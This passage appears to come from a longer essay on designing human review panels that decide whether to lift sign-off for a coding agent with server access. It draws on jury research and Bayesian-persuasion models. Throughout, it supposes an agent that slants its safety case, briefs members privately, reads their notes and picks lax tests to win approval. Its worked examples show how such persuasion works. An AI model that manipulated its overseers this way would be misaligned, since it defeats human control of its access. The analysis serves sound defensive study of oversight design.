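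An agent that writes the file can bias this pool before the members meet. Suppose its safety case contains ten points in favour of dropping the human sign-off, and each of the five members remembers four of them at random. If everybody shares what they remember, the panel will hear about nine of the ten. Each member will then have heard about five new reasons to approve, and these will sound like their colleagues' own assessments even though they all came from the file. If the safety case left out the kind of server used in the tests, no member can raise it in discussion unless they know it from elsewhere.

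This does not happen in every discussion. Burdea and Woon found that conversation doubled groups' success rate on hard statements, which most participants had initially judged wrongly. They had reasoned that if chatting only added information pointing one way, it would help groups on easy statements and hurt them on hard ones, but they found the reverse. It is unclear how much of the benefit of conversation would remain if one interested party had supplied all the facts, but a panel can avoid that situation. Each member could examine different evidence before the meeting, then share it in the discussion. One might rerun a test, another interview the engineers who operate the servers, and a third read the raw logs.

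Members can also influence each other by visibly changing their minds. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people join text chats in which an AI argued for healthier eating habits. Three-quarters of them shared the chat with a second AI named Yuu, which at first raised doubts. Yuu accepted the argument in the third of five turns for some participants and never accepted it for others.

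People's attitudes shifted more when Yuu accepted the persuader's argument, and most if they had made small talk with Yuu beforehand. Their own acceptance of the argument rose just as Yuu accepted it. When Yuu kept resisting, the persuader had less effect. People followed Yuu's lead even though the application had introduced it as a "dialogue agent", which identified it as a machine. A human colleague whose judgment they respected might well have had more influence.

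Few people oppose healthy eating, and agreeing that one should eat better commits them to nothing, so the effect on a serious decision could be much smaller. Still, the experiment gives a reason to be careful about live question sessions. If the agent answers a hard question smoothly and one member says this settles the matter, the others may feel that the objection is closed, even though they have learned little about the answer from that remark. Members could agree to ask their questions, write down the replies, and say what they think of them only after the agent has left. The same caution applies to an AI assistant that comments during the session, because members may concede a point if the assistant does.

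None of these experiments combines a current AI persuader with a panel of people who deliberate. Klein and Epley's groups faced human liars, Baker and colleagues' participants never spoke to each other, and each of Sasaki and Inaba's chats included only one human. A fairly simple experiment could test this combination directly. Groups of five would read a technical file on a question with a known answer, and an AI would argue for the correct answer in half of the groups and for a wrong one in the rest. Members would vote privately before and after meeting the AI, and again after talking among themselves. Comparing the last two votes would show whether discussion tends to undo the AI's influence or spread it.

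### Writing down a judgment before talking

Committees are often advised to have members write down their judgments privately before discussion begins. This is supposed to preserve what each person thought before anyone could influence them, and committing to a judgment in writing is supposed to make people harder to sway. The evidence for the first effect is stronger than the evidence for the second.

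In several of the experiments above, participants recorded their own judgments first. Burdea and Woon's students all reported privately how likely they thought each statement was to be true, well before the group stage, and their votes still converged after a chat. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants entered an answer before seeing any advice, and most of those who disagreed with three unanimous advisers about someone's income then abandoned their own answer. Like the tissue study, these experiments show that writing an answer down is not enough to keep it independent. Because everyone wrote an answer first, the experiments can't show whether people would have given way even more often without doing so.

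*Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of writing and talking. In the experiment, 111 students privately rated the truthfulness of four news stories on a six-point scale. They then argued for their view of each story, either in writing or in a six-minute discussion between three people, and rated it again. For fake stories, the accuracy score rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion and from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing, though the rise after writing could be due to chance. Ratings of real stories did not improve in either case. The result is tentative because the experiment used only two fake stories, both about health, but it suggests that private judgment works as preparation for discussion and not as a replacement for it.

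Each student had to present their arguments in turn before open discussion began, which prevented the first or loudest speaker from setting the direction. A panel could easily copy this rule.

More elaborate preparation has had mixed results. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people to 391 groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes writing about their view, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others worked through similar questions with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The researchers then used the chatbot's underlying AI model to score all the discussions for features such as quality of justifications and respect for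 counterarguments.

Writing alone did not make the discussions detectably better than watching the video. It made people less sure that they understood the policy, which may be healthy, but it also made their opinions slightly more extreme. People tend to think of reasons for a view when they explain it. Talking to the chatbot did help, with about 62% of the groups whose members had done so scoring above the median control group. The improvement was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed.

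Li and colleagues measured how well people argued about topics with no correct answer, so they could not test whether people were right. A panel could discuss a slanted file courteously and with good reasoning and still approve something dangerous. Discussion also narrowed members' differences of opinion most in the groups prepared by the chatbot. Such agreement is welcome in a political debate but less clearly so on a panel, where it may mean that an error has spread.

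Using a chatbot for this purpose would also add another AI system to the process. During the preparation stage, 30% of the people who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, total opinion change was about the same in every condition, so Li and colleagues saw no sign that the chatbot had steered people overall. But they had designed it to be neutral, and a panel would have to verify that any model it used was neutral too. A human chair could ask the same questions, but this experiment didn't test that.

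On this evidence, recording private judgments is useful mainly because it shows the panel what the discussion changed. In the coding example, each member could write down a verdict, the evidence behind it and any claims they have not checked, and give this to the chair before the meeting. The members would then talk without the agent present and vote again in secret. Suppose the private verdicts were three to two against dropping the sign-off, and the final vote is five to nothing in favour. The three who changed their minds should be able to say why. An engineer's rerun of the tests would have given them new evidence. But if they were persuaded by a point from the agent's summary that a colleague repeated with conviction, somebody should check that point before the vote takes effect.

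## Criminal juries and the choice between majority and unanimity

Like a review panel, a criminal jury reaches a single decision from evidence that others selected, while trained advocates try to persuade it. Some court rules limit who can communicate with jurors and how, and a panel could adopt several of these fairly easily. The rule that all jurors must agree is harder to judge because, according to a well-known argument, it can cause the wrongful convictions that lawyers expect it to prevent.

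### How courts shield jurors from persuasion

In a typical American trial, the court summons jurors at random, so neither side can try to influence them beforehand. Lawyers can challenge a juror who seems biased, and can remove a limited number without giving a reason. Both sides present their evidence in open court, where every juror hears it and the other side can respond to it. The jurors deliberate in secret, and their service ends with the trial.

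During the trial, nobody may discuss the case with a juror in private. Remmer v. United States (1954) concerned a tax trial in which someone had told a juror that he could profit from a verdict for the defendant. The Supreme Court held that courts must presume such contact harmful unless the government proves otherwise. A private remark is dangerous even without a bribe, because the opposing lawyer can't answer it and the other jurors don't know their colleague heard it.

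The equivalent for a panel would be to ban private channels, where an interested party can tell members different things, and allow only public ones, where every member gets the same message. The coding agent could not then tell the security specialist that the operations staff are satisfied while telling the operations staff that the security specialist is. Members could put all their questions to the agent in one shared thread.

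Such a rule would be easy to adopt but hard to enforce. A juror meets the defendant's lawyer only in court, whereas a panel member may use the agent, or another copy of the same model, all day for ordinary work. A member who asks it to summarize a test log has communicated with it privately, perhaps without noticing. The ban would also have to cover related models, at least for anything connected with the case.

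Courts closely guard the secrecy of jury deliberations. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine et al., 2001) recounts that after researchers' recordings of several federal juries drew intense protest in 1955, the federal government and most states banned access to the jury room. A review panel has a more practical reason for secrecy. An agent that maintains the company's servers may be able to read the documents and chats in which members discuss it, and could tailor its next answer to whichever member is wavering. The panel should keep its notes where the agent has no access.

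Panels can be selected only partly at random, because five random citizens could not assess a safety case. A company could keep a pool of 30 qualified reviewers and draw five by lot for each proposal. Each reviewer would serve on one proposal in six, and the agent would not know in advance which reviewers to cultivate. Reviewers would still serve repeatedly, and it is unclear how that experience would affect them. Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2002), in *Are Hung Juries A Problem?*, studied felony trials in four large American courts. They found that 54% of jurors on hung juries, which fail to agree on a verdict, had served before, compared with 38% on juries that reached a verdict. An earlier study of 175 trials in Kentucky found the opposite pattern.

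A panel should copy only some of the challenges used in jury selection. Removing a reviewer who has a financial stake in the agent makes sense, but a developer that could remove reviewers without giving a reason would presumably remove the sceptics. A panel also doesn't automatically hear from an opposing side, as a jury does, so it needs someone assigned to argue for rejection.

### The price of requiring every vote

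Suppose five members each judge a proposal wrongly 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. Under majority rule, Condorcet's formula gives the panel a 5.8% chance of a wrong decision. Requiring all five votes for approval lowers the chance of approving a bad proposal to about 0.03% (0.2⁵), but raises the chance of rejecting a good one to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), because a single mistaken vote is enough to block it.

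| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

The best rule depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If safe and unsafe proposals are equally common, moving from three votes to four is worthwhile when a false approval does more than four times the harm of a false rejection. Moving from four to five is worthwhile only when a false approval does more than 64 times the harm. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, his ratio would favour the four-vote rule in this example.

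For an agent with access to a company's main servers, a ratio above 64 is not absurd, because a false rejection means engineers keep signing off changes, while a false approval might mean losing control of the servers. But a panel that rejects two-thirds of safe proposals may not last long in that form, since the engineers would look for ways around it.

The 0.03% is the least reliable figure in the table because it depends on the members failing independently. In the misleading cases described earlier, each member has a 60% chance of approving a proposal that should be blocked, and all five do so about 8% of the time. That is much lower than the 68% under majority rule, but about 240 times the figure in the table. The 8% applies when the file is misleading by chance, and an agent that selects its evidence to win all five votes may get unanimous approval more often.

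### Why a juror might vote against their own judgment

The table also rests on the assumption that members vote according to their own reading of the evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued that unanimity gives members a reason to vote differently.

Suppose a conviction requires guilty votes from all five jurors, who consider guilt and innocence equally likely before the trial. Each juror then forms a private impression of the evidence, which economists call a signal, and each signal is right 70% of the time. One juror's signal points to innocence. This juror's vote changes the outcome only if the other four all vote guilty, in which case the juror is called pivotal. When deciding how to vote, the juror may therefore assume that the others have all voted guilty.

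If those four followed their own signals, they all saw signs of guilt. Each of their signals multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the juror's own contrary signal divides the odds by the same amount. The resulting odds are 2.33³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% probability of guilt. Unless the juror needs to be more than 93% sure to convict, it is rational to vote guilty despite their own impression.

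But the other jurors can reason the same way, and if everyone always voted guilty, the votes would carry no information. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror gains by changing strategy alone, jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty only some of the time. If jurors need to be just over 50% sure to convict, the rate is 58%, which gives the following results for a jury of five.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
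|---|---|---|
| Majority, each juror following their own signal | 16% | 16% |
| Unanimity, each juror following their own signal | 0.2% | 83% |
| Unanimity, jurors voting strategically | 18% | 49% |

With strategic voting, unanimity is worse than majority rule on both counts. Adding jurors doesn't help. With twelve, the same calculation gives a wrongful conviction rate of 21%, because each juror has even more reason to defer to the others.

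For a review panel, a vote to approve corresponds to a jury's vote to convict. Suppose one member of a five-person panel reran a test of the coding agent and got a worrying result. If approval must be unanimous, that member might vote to approve, thinking that the result was probably a fluke if the other four are satisfied, and that the proposal will fail anyway if they aren't. If two or three members reason this way about separate warnings, the panel can unanimously approve a proposal that several of them had grounds to stop.

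The danger depends heavily on the approval threshold, though. A member who must be 95% sure that a proposal is safe will not accept odds of 12.7 to 1, and will vote to reject because of the worrying test. With these numbers, members have no reason to vote against their own signals under unanimity if their threshold is between about 93% and 98.6%. The same is true of a four-vote rule for thresholds between 70% and 93%, and of majority rule for thresholds between 30% and 70%. The problem is combining a strict voting rule with lenient members. A company could do this by accident if it required unanimity out of caution but told members to approve whatever seemed more likely safe than not.

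### Whether people really vote this way

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument in the laboratory. Groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions under either majority rule or unanimity, and some groups could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. When private information is right 70% of the time, the theory predicts that 31% of people whose information points to innocence will vote this way in groups of three, and 65% in groups of six.

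The theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts. Contrary to the theory, larger groups that needed a unanimous verdict did not convict the innocent more often. One likely reason is that a few people who stick to their own information can block a unanimous verdict. In the five-person example, if one juror always follows their own signal and the other four vote strategically as before, wrongful convictions fall from 18% to under 8%. With two such jurors, they fall to about 3%. A panel might get some of this benefit by asking members to vote as if the decision were theirs alone, although nobody seems to have tested that instruction on reviewers.

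Having people vote one after another does not solve the problem, at least in theory. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a proof by Dekel and Piccione (2000) that the same unintuitive predictions hold under sequential voting.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan's reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, accounts for two differences between real juries and their model. One is that a split jury usually leads to a mistrial and perhaps a new trial, not an acquittal. A juror's vote therefore also matters when all the others vote to acquit, and voting guilty against one's own impression would then block a correct acquittal. This gives jurors a reason to vote honestly. The reason is weaker for members of a review panel, because a proposal without unanimous approval is normally rejected, much as a split jury acquits in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

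The other difference is that jurors talk, so a member can learn what the others found instead of guessing it from how they might vote. If the member with the worrying rerun describes it, and the other four say what they checked, all five can weigh the same evidence. This works best when members have similar thresholds. A very cautious member might keep quiet about a reassuring test for fear of tipping a colleague towards approval, and an eager one might play down a warning. Feddersen's later work made him doubtful about unanimity here too. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes him as saying that it "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

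A panel can reduce this problem by keeping a record that all five members can read and that automatically includes every test a member runs. The panel then relies less on what each member chooses to mention.

### First ballots and private doubts

Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, used questionnaires from about 3,500 jurors in 367 trials, held in the same four courts that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied. When a substantial majority (at least eight of twelve, for example) favoured conviction on the first vote, the jury convicted 89% of the time. When a substantial majority favoured acquittal, it acquitted 87% of the time.

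These figures don't prove that majorities wear minorities down, because strong evidence would produce both a lopsided first vote and a matching verdict. Discussion also had some effect. Nearly a quarter of jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberation, and 80% of the juries that began closely split ended up leaning clearly one way. Still, what panel members believe when they first vote is likely to decide most cases. Improving what they see beforehand, such as by adding independent tests and limiting the agent's summary, probably matters more than refining the discussion.

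The jurors also reported what they would have decided alone. Between 38% and 54% of juries, depending on the count, had at least one member who privately disagreed with the outcome. Some jurors may have misread the question, for instance by giving the view they held before deliberating, so the true share could be lower. Even so, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. A panel could ask its members the same question after voting and pass the answers on with the decision.

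A veto helps only if jurors are willing to use it. Of 167 jurors who would have acquitted when the majority of their jury favoured conviction, 59 (35%) held out until the jury hung. Of 184 who would have convicted when the majority favoured acquittal, only 23 (12.5%) held out. Jurors who gave way had been less certain on the first vote than those who held out, and were more likely to say they had too little time to express their views. Giving each objector a fixed period to speak would be an easy remedy for the lack of time.

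Secret ballots may also help. About 53% of holdouts sat on juries that used them, compared with 47% of dissenters who gave way and 37% of jurors in the majority. This is only a correlation, and juries that already sense disagreement may be more likely to vote in secret.

### What unanimity does to a discussion

Juries that don't need unanimity deliberate for less time and often stop once they have enough votes, according to the research that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues review. Some of that research used mock juries, in which volunteers decide a staged case. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983) distinguished verdict-driven juries, which vote early and organize the discussion around the verdicts, from evidence-driven juries, which first try to agree on what happened. Majority rules encouraged the verdict-driven style, while unanimity encouraged the evidence-driven one. Verdict-driven mock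 juries were also more likely to deadlock. Similarly, the real juries that hung had taken their first vote earlier than those that reached a verdict.

If a panel collects private verdicts before its meeting, the chair can keep them sealed. Announcing a three-to-two split would invite members to defend their positions before anyone has gone through the test records.

In practice, unanimity blocks far fewer decisions than the table predicts. The table's five-member panel fails to approve 67% of safe proposals, but only 6.2% of felony juries hung in the 30 counties for which Hannaford-Agor and colleagues had complete data. In the 1950s, Kalven and Zeisel found that juries hung in 5.6% of trials where the law required unanimity and 3.1% where it did not. The gap between 67% and 6% arises largely because jurors discuss the case and give way to each other. That is reassuring if the minority was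 mistaken, but it also means unanimity stops fewer wrong decisions than the table predicts. Courtroom data can't show how often the jurors who gave way were right, because nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty.

The judge's opinion is the closest thing to a check on the jury's verdict. Judges would have convicted in 93.7% of the cases where the jury convicted on most charges, but would have acquitted in only 39.3% of the cases where the jury acquitted on most charges. The juries thus seem to have demanded more proof than the judges did, and a safety panel should lean the same way. The comparison can't show whether unanimity caused this difference or whether ordinary citizens are simply more lenient.

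When a jury reports that it is stuck, many judges ask jurors in the minority to reconsider in light of the majority's view. This instruction is called an Allen charge, after an 1896 case. In the four courts, 10 of the 20 juries that heard the charge reached a verdict, as did 8 of the 16 that received no help. The numbers are small and judges may have used the charge in harder cases, but these results give no reason to think that pressing the minority helps juries reach a verdict. It also seems a poor way to find out who is right, because it appeals to how many jurors are in the majority rather than to anything they know.

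In 1995 Arizona adopted a better rule, which lets a deadlocked jury tell the judge and lawyers which issues divide it. The court can then allow further evidence or argument. The study recorded no use of this rule to introduce new evidence, so the case for it rests on judges' anecdotes. It would still suit a review panel well. If members disagree about whether the tests resemble the company's main servers, they can postpone the decision and have an engineer run the agent on a copy of a main server. A panel with this option also has less reason to force a decision on a doubtful case.

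### Six jurors or twelve

In 1970, the US Supreme Court ruled that criminal juries need not have twelve members. Six states now hold some criminal trials with six jurors, according to Sherman (2026), *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*. In 2020, the Court required unanimous verdicts in all states. It is now reconsidering jury size in the case of a Florida chiropractor whom a six-person jury convicted of practising with a suspended licence, and is scheduled to hear argument on January 13, 2027 (Supreme Court docket *No. 25-6623*). The chiropractor's lawyers rely on what the word "jury" meant in 1791, not on evidence about which jury size produces better decisions.

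Social science research bears on how well dissent survives. Saks and Marti (1997) pooled earlier studies and found that juries of twelve hang more often than juries of six. Kalven and Zeisel had already offered a likely explanation. They found that lone holdouts had usually started deliberation with allies, and concluded that a juror needs allies at the start to resist to the end.

A small jury is less likely to give a dissenter an ally. Suppose that one qualified person in five would see a serious flaw in a case. A randomly chosen group of twelve has a 73% chance of including at least two of them, a group of six has a 34% chance, and a panel of five has a 26% chance. The panel of five has a 67% chance of including at least one, but that person would often be alone. Instead of relying on chance for a second sceptic, a company could draw three members by lot and appoint two who have found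 flaws in earlier safety cases.

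## Economic models of a lobbyist persuading a committee

In the jury models, the evidence is given and the question is how jurors should vote on it. But a prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, and the coding agent built some of the tests used to evaluate it. Economists have studied how much an interested party gains from choosing what evidence to produce, and how a committee's voting rule affects what that party reveals. Unanimity performs much better in their models than in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's.

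### A prosecutor who cannot lie

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The prosecutor can decide what to investigate, but must by law report the full results truthfully.

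If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% chance of guilt is below the 50% needed to convict. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate test. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants, the test is positive for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A positive result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people, despite knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

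The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the judge's beliefs after the test only have to average out to the original 30%. The test leaves the judge certain of innocence in 40 cases and undecided in the other 60. The prosecutor loses no convictions in those 40 cases, because the judge would have acquitted anyway. The test doesn't make the judge more accurate, since following it gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as acquitting everyone.

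The same arithmetic applies to a review panel if approval takes the place of conviction. Suppose 30% of the agents that request server access are safe, and the panel approves any agent that is at least 50% likely to be safe. If every safe agent and three in seven unsafe ones pass a set of tests, the panel approves 60% of requests, even if it sees every result. The panel could remedy this by choosing the tests itself, but it may not know enough to do so. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) points out that regulators of complex industries depend heavily on those industries for the expertise to evaluate a project. A panel might similarly depend on the agent to learn which tests are possible.

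### Three members with different thresholds

Now let three members vote on a system that is safe with probability 0.3. Their approval thresholds are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. They all see the same test result, and they have no other evidence. The agent's best test again passes every safe system, since this adds to its approvals and also makes a pass more convincing. If a share *x* of unsafe systems pass as well, the probability that a system is safe after passing is

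0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

The agent can raise *x* until this probability falls to *t*, the threshold of the member it needs to convince. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (0.3/0.7) × (1 − *t*)/*t*

Bardhi and Guo prove a general version of this formula for unanimous committees. The figures for the three members are as follows.

| Who must be convinced | Calculation | Unsafe systems approved | All systems approved |
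|---|---|---|---|
| The most lenient member, deciding alone (0.5) | 3/7 × 0.5/0.5 | 43% | 60% |
| A majority (0.5 and 0.6) | 3/7 × 0.4/0.6 | 29% | 50% |
| Everyone (0.5, 0.6 and 0.9) | 3/7 × 0.1/0.9 | 5% | 33% |

Under majority rule, any evidence that convinces the member with a threshold of 0.6 also convinces the member with a threshold of 0.5, and together they outvote the third. Under unanimity, the agent must also convince the member with a threshold of 0.9, so it chooses a much more accurate test.

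The panel approves every safe system under all three rules. In the jury table, unanimity blocked 67% of safe proposals because the evidence stayed the same while the rule became stricter. Here, even the most lenient member benefits from unanimity, because the panel then makes the right decision 97% of the time, compared with 70% when that member decides alone.

This protection comes from the strictest member's threshold, not from the number of votes. Three members who each had a threshold of 0.5 would approve 43% of unsafe systems even under unanimity. A developer could undo most of the benefit by getting the strictest member replaced. A written standard that raised every member's threshold to 0.9 would be harder to undermine, and if test results were public, it would give the same 5% approval rate for unsafe systems under any voting rule.

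### Members who fear different things

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs a public test of a proposed policy before a group votes on it. The politician can choose any test at no cost, and the voters start with the same beliefs and have no evidence of their own. Every voter likes unanimity at least as much as any other voting rule if all voters rank the possible facts in the same order, from best to worst for the proposal, and agree on which of them would justify approval. They can still differ in how sure they need to be, as the three panel members do. If voters agree only on the ranking, some may find unanimity too strict, but if a majority would have rejected the proposal without the test, a majority still has no reason to prefer simple majority rule to a stricter one.

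When interests conflict, majority rule can leave everyone worse off than with no test. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a policy will benefit one of three voters and hurt the other two, and each is equally likely to be the winner. The winner gains 1.1 and each loser loses 1. Without information all three would vote no, and with full information two would. The politician runs a test that identifies one loser. The other two now each have an even chance of being the winner and an expected gain of (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, so they vote yes. The policy always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

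Members can have this problem even if they would all agree once they knew the truth. Suppose an agent is safe with probability 0.4, and otherwise is equally likely to leak passwords or to cause outages. Approving a safe agent is worth 1 to each of three members. Approving one that leaks passwords is worth −4 to the security specialist and −1 to the others, and approving one that causes outages is worth −4 to the operations engineer and −1 to the others. Under majority rule, the agent can arrange tests that sometimes rule out leaks and sometimes rule out outages. Each result persuades one specialist and the third member, so the panel approves 67% of flawed agents. Under unanimity, every result has to persuade both specialists, and the panel approves 27% of flawed agents. The panel could also prevent this tactic by requiring both kinds of test every time.

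In principle, a panel could go further and commit to refusing any proposal that comes without a fully informative test. Alonso and Câmara explain why this commitment is hard to keep. If a test is very good but incomplete, most members will want to approve the proposal, and they will have the votes to do it. The minority would struggle to prove that the test was not informative enough. A voting rule is easier to enforce because anyone can count votes.

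Replacing a test with an outside expert's opinion doesn't help a committee if the interested party picks the expert. Alonso and Câmara show that a politician who can choose any endorser can get approval as often as with the test that suits the politician best. The politician's ideal endorser is less biased towards the proposal than the politician, but more biased than the voters.

### Leaving the decision to the strictest member

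Panel members can often investigate for themselves, though this takes time. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) adds such investigation to the model. A lobbyist publishes a test result, each member may then put effort into privately gathering more evidence, and all members vote simultaneously. Akkar proves that no other voting rule approves fewer bad policies, blocks fewer good ones or requires less effort from members than letting the most demanding member decide alone.

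The most demanding member is the one who would insist on the most certainty before approving without further checks. That level of certainty depends partly on how easily they can investigate. A reviewer who needs to be only 60% sure to approve, but can rerun a test in minutes, may hold out for stronger evidence than a colleague who needs to be 70% sure and would take a week to check anything.

The result holds because of how the lobbyist responds when this member decides alone. An independent investigation might turn out badly for the lobbyist, who therefore supplies just enough evidence to make one unnecessary. The same evidence would satisfy any other committee, because members who share a decision have less reason to investigate than someone who decides alone. Under any other rule, the lobbyist could therefore run the same test and win approval at least as often. Good policies always pass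 already, so any extra approvals must be of bad ones.

In this model nobody ends up investigating, because the possibility of an investigation is enough to make the lobbyist provide good evidence. In a real review, somebody still has to check that the agent reports its results honestly. But the model suggests that it is worth making checks easy even if reviewers seldom use them. For example, the company could keep a copy of a main server ready for reruns.

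Akkar's theorem needs some strong assumptions. Members must agree that good policies should pass and bad ones should not. Where several patterns of behaviour are stable, Akkar assumes the one that suits the lobbyist best. The lobbyist must also be free to run any test at no cost. In Akkar's example of what happens otherwise, a policy is good with probability 0.5 and the lobbyist has only two tests to choose from. If a member with a threshold of 0.8 decides, 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones pass. If a member with a threshold of 0.6 decides, the lobbyist switches to the other test, and all the good policies and two-thirds of the bad ones pass. Tests of AI agents are probably more like those in this example, since few of them pass every safe system. If so, a strict reviewer would block some safe systems too.

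### Why private evidence changes the verdict on unanimity

Alonso and Câmara's voters, unlike Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors, have no private evidence to vote against, so it does not matter whether they consider that their vote might be decisive. The voting rule affects only how much the politician has to reveal.

Akkar notes that these two lines of research lead to conflicting advice. Persico (2004) studied committees whose members gather their own evidence and hear from no lobbyist. In that setting, requiring a large majority is often a mistake because it discourages members from gathering evidence.

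A review panel falls somewhere between the two. If nearly everything in the file comes from the agent, the case for unanimity is strong. The case weakens as members run more of their own tests, unless they share all the results.

Majority rule can be vulnerable to persuasion even when voters have private evidence. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2025) studies a large election in which voters collectively have enough private information to reach the right result on their own. It shows that a persuader who supplies additional information can still bring about any outcome in some equilibrium. An earlier version (Heese and Lauermann, 2021) reports that the method also works in committees with as few as 15 members. The same election may have other equilibria in which the persuader fails, so the result does not show how often persuasion would succeed.

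### Telling members different things

A lobbyist who can message each voter privately can always win in some cases where public messages would never work. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters. The truth is A, B or C, each equally likely. Two voters gain 1/2 from a proposal if the truth is A and lose 1 if it is not. Two others have the same stake in B, and two more in C. The seventh voter always benefits from the proposal, which needs four votes to pass.

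Public messages cannot produce four votes. The first pair will vote yes only if A is at least two-thirds likely, and the second pair only if B is. A and B cannot both be that likely at once, so the sender can win at most three votes, from one pair and the seventh voter.

With private messages, the sender observes the truth and advises four people to vote yes: the pair that benefits, the seventh voter, and one of the remaining four at random. A voter with a stake in A always gets this advice if the truth is A, and gets it with probability 1/4 if the truth is B or C. A voter who gets the advice therefore puts the probability of A at 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two-thirds, which is just enough for a yes. The proposal passes every time, although one of the four yes votes is always against that voter's own interest. Chan, Li and Wang (2015) explain in *Discriminatory Persuasion* that such schemes work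 because each voter belongs to several possible winning coalitions and cannot tell which one they are in.

The scheme would fail if the voters compared messages. They would find only one pair in which both members had received a yes. This would reveal the truth, and the fourth supporter would switch sides.

The voters in Castiglioni and Gatti's model want different things even when they know the facts, which should be less common on a safety panel. In the three-threshold example, if members vote on their own judgment, private messages raise false approvals under majority rule only slightly, from 29% to 33%. The agent achieves this by persuading the members with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 to approve some unsafe systems, and the members with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 to approve others.

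Members who think about when their votes matter are far easier to exploit. Bardhi and Guo prove that under any rule short of unanimity, an agent that can coordinate its private messages can get such members to approve almost everything. Suppose it nearly always recommends approval to all three members, but recommends it to exactly two of them in one safe case in 100 and one unsafe case in 10,000. A member who receives a recommendation to approve reasons that their vote matters only if exactly one colleague votes yes. In those cases the system is about 98% likely to be safe, so even the member who requires a 90% chance of safety votes yes.

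A member who voted as if deciding alone would notice that the agent recommends approval almost every time, learn nothing from the recommendation, and vote no. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) notes that in most research, the large majority of voters are not strategic. Many panels would therefore probably resist this scheme.

When approval must be unanimous, the agent gains nothing from messaging members privately. Each member's vote matters only if everyone else approves, so members can act as if the agent has already convinced the others. Bardhi and Guo show that the agent does just as well by using public messages or approaching members one at a time.

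Members of a panel that uses majority rule can also compare what the agent told them, though Bardhi and Guo warn that they may ignore each other and follow the agent's advice. The panel could attach a personal downside to approval, for instance by having each supporter sign a statement of responsibility. In *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), supporting the sender's proposal has such a downside for voters, and the sender can still exploit differences in its size through private messages. In their 2018 working paper, however, approval is no longer certain if no voter, deciding alone and without persuasion, would have approved the proposal.

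If members need separate briefings, each briefing could cover only that member's speciality. Bardhi and Guo find that an agent restricted in this way can never be certain of approval. They also find that, under rules short of unanimity, every member is better off than if the agent could coordinate its messages. Under unanimity, the agent may tell the strictest specialists the whole truth about their own areas, because the more lenient members will then rely on the specialists' votes and approve.

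Private persuasion can also be easier to plan. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) shows that a computer can find the best private messages efficiently but, in general, cannot efficiently find even a rough approximation to the best public message. That difficulty arises in elections with many voters and possible facts, so it does little to protect a small panel such as the three-threshold one, where finding the best public test took one line of algebra.

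### Fixing the share of approvals in advance

A panel that handles many similar requests could decide beforehand how many to approve. Bergemann, Gan and Li call this a quota rule in *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2026). The panel announces the quota, the agent chooses a test, and the panel approves the requests with the best results until it has filled the quota.

Suppose that 30 of 100 requests are safe and the panel will approve exactly 30. With the prosecutor's lax test, 60 requests pass, and the panel must pick 30 at random, about 15 safe and 15 unsafe. With an accurate test, the panel approves the 30 safe ones. The agent gets 30 approvals either way, so the lax test no longer wins it more approvals. If the agent cares even slightly about the panel approving the right requests, it will choose the accurate test.

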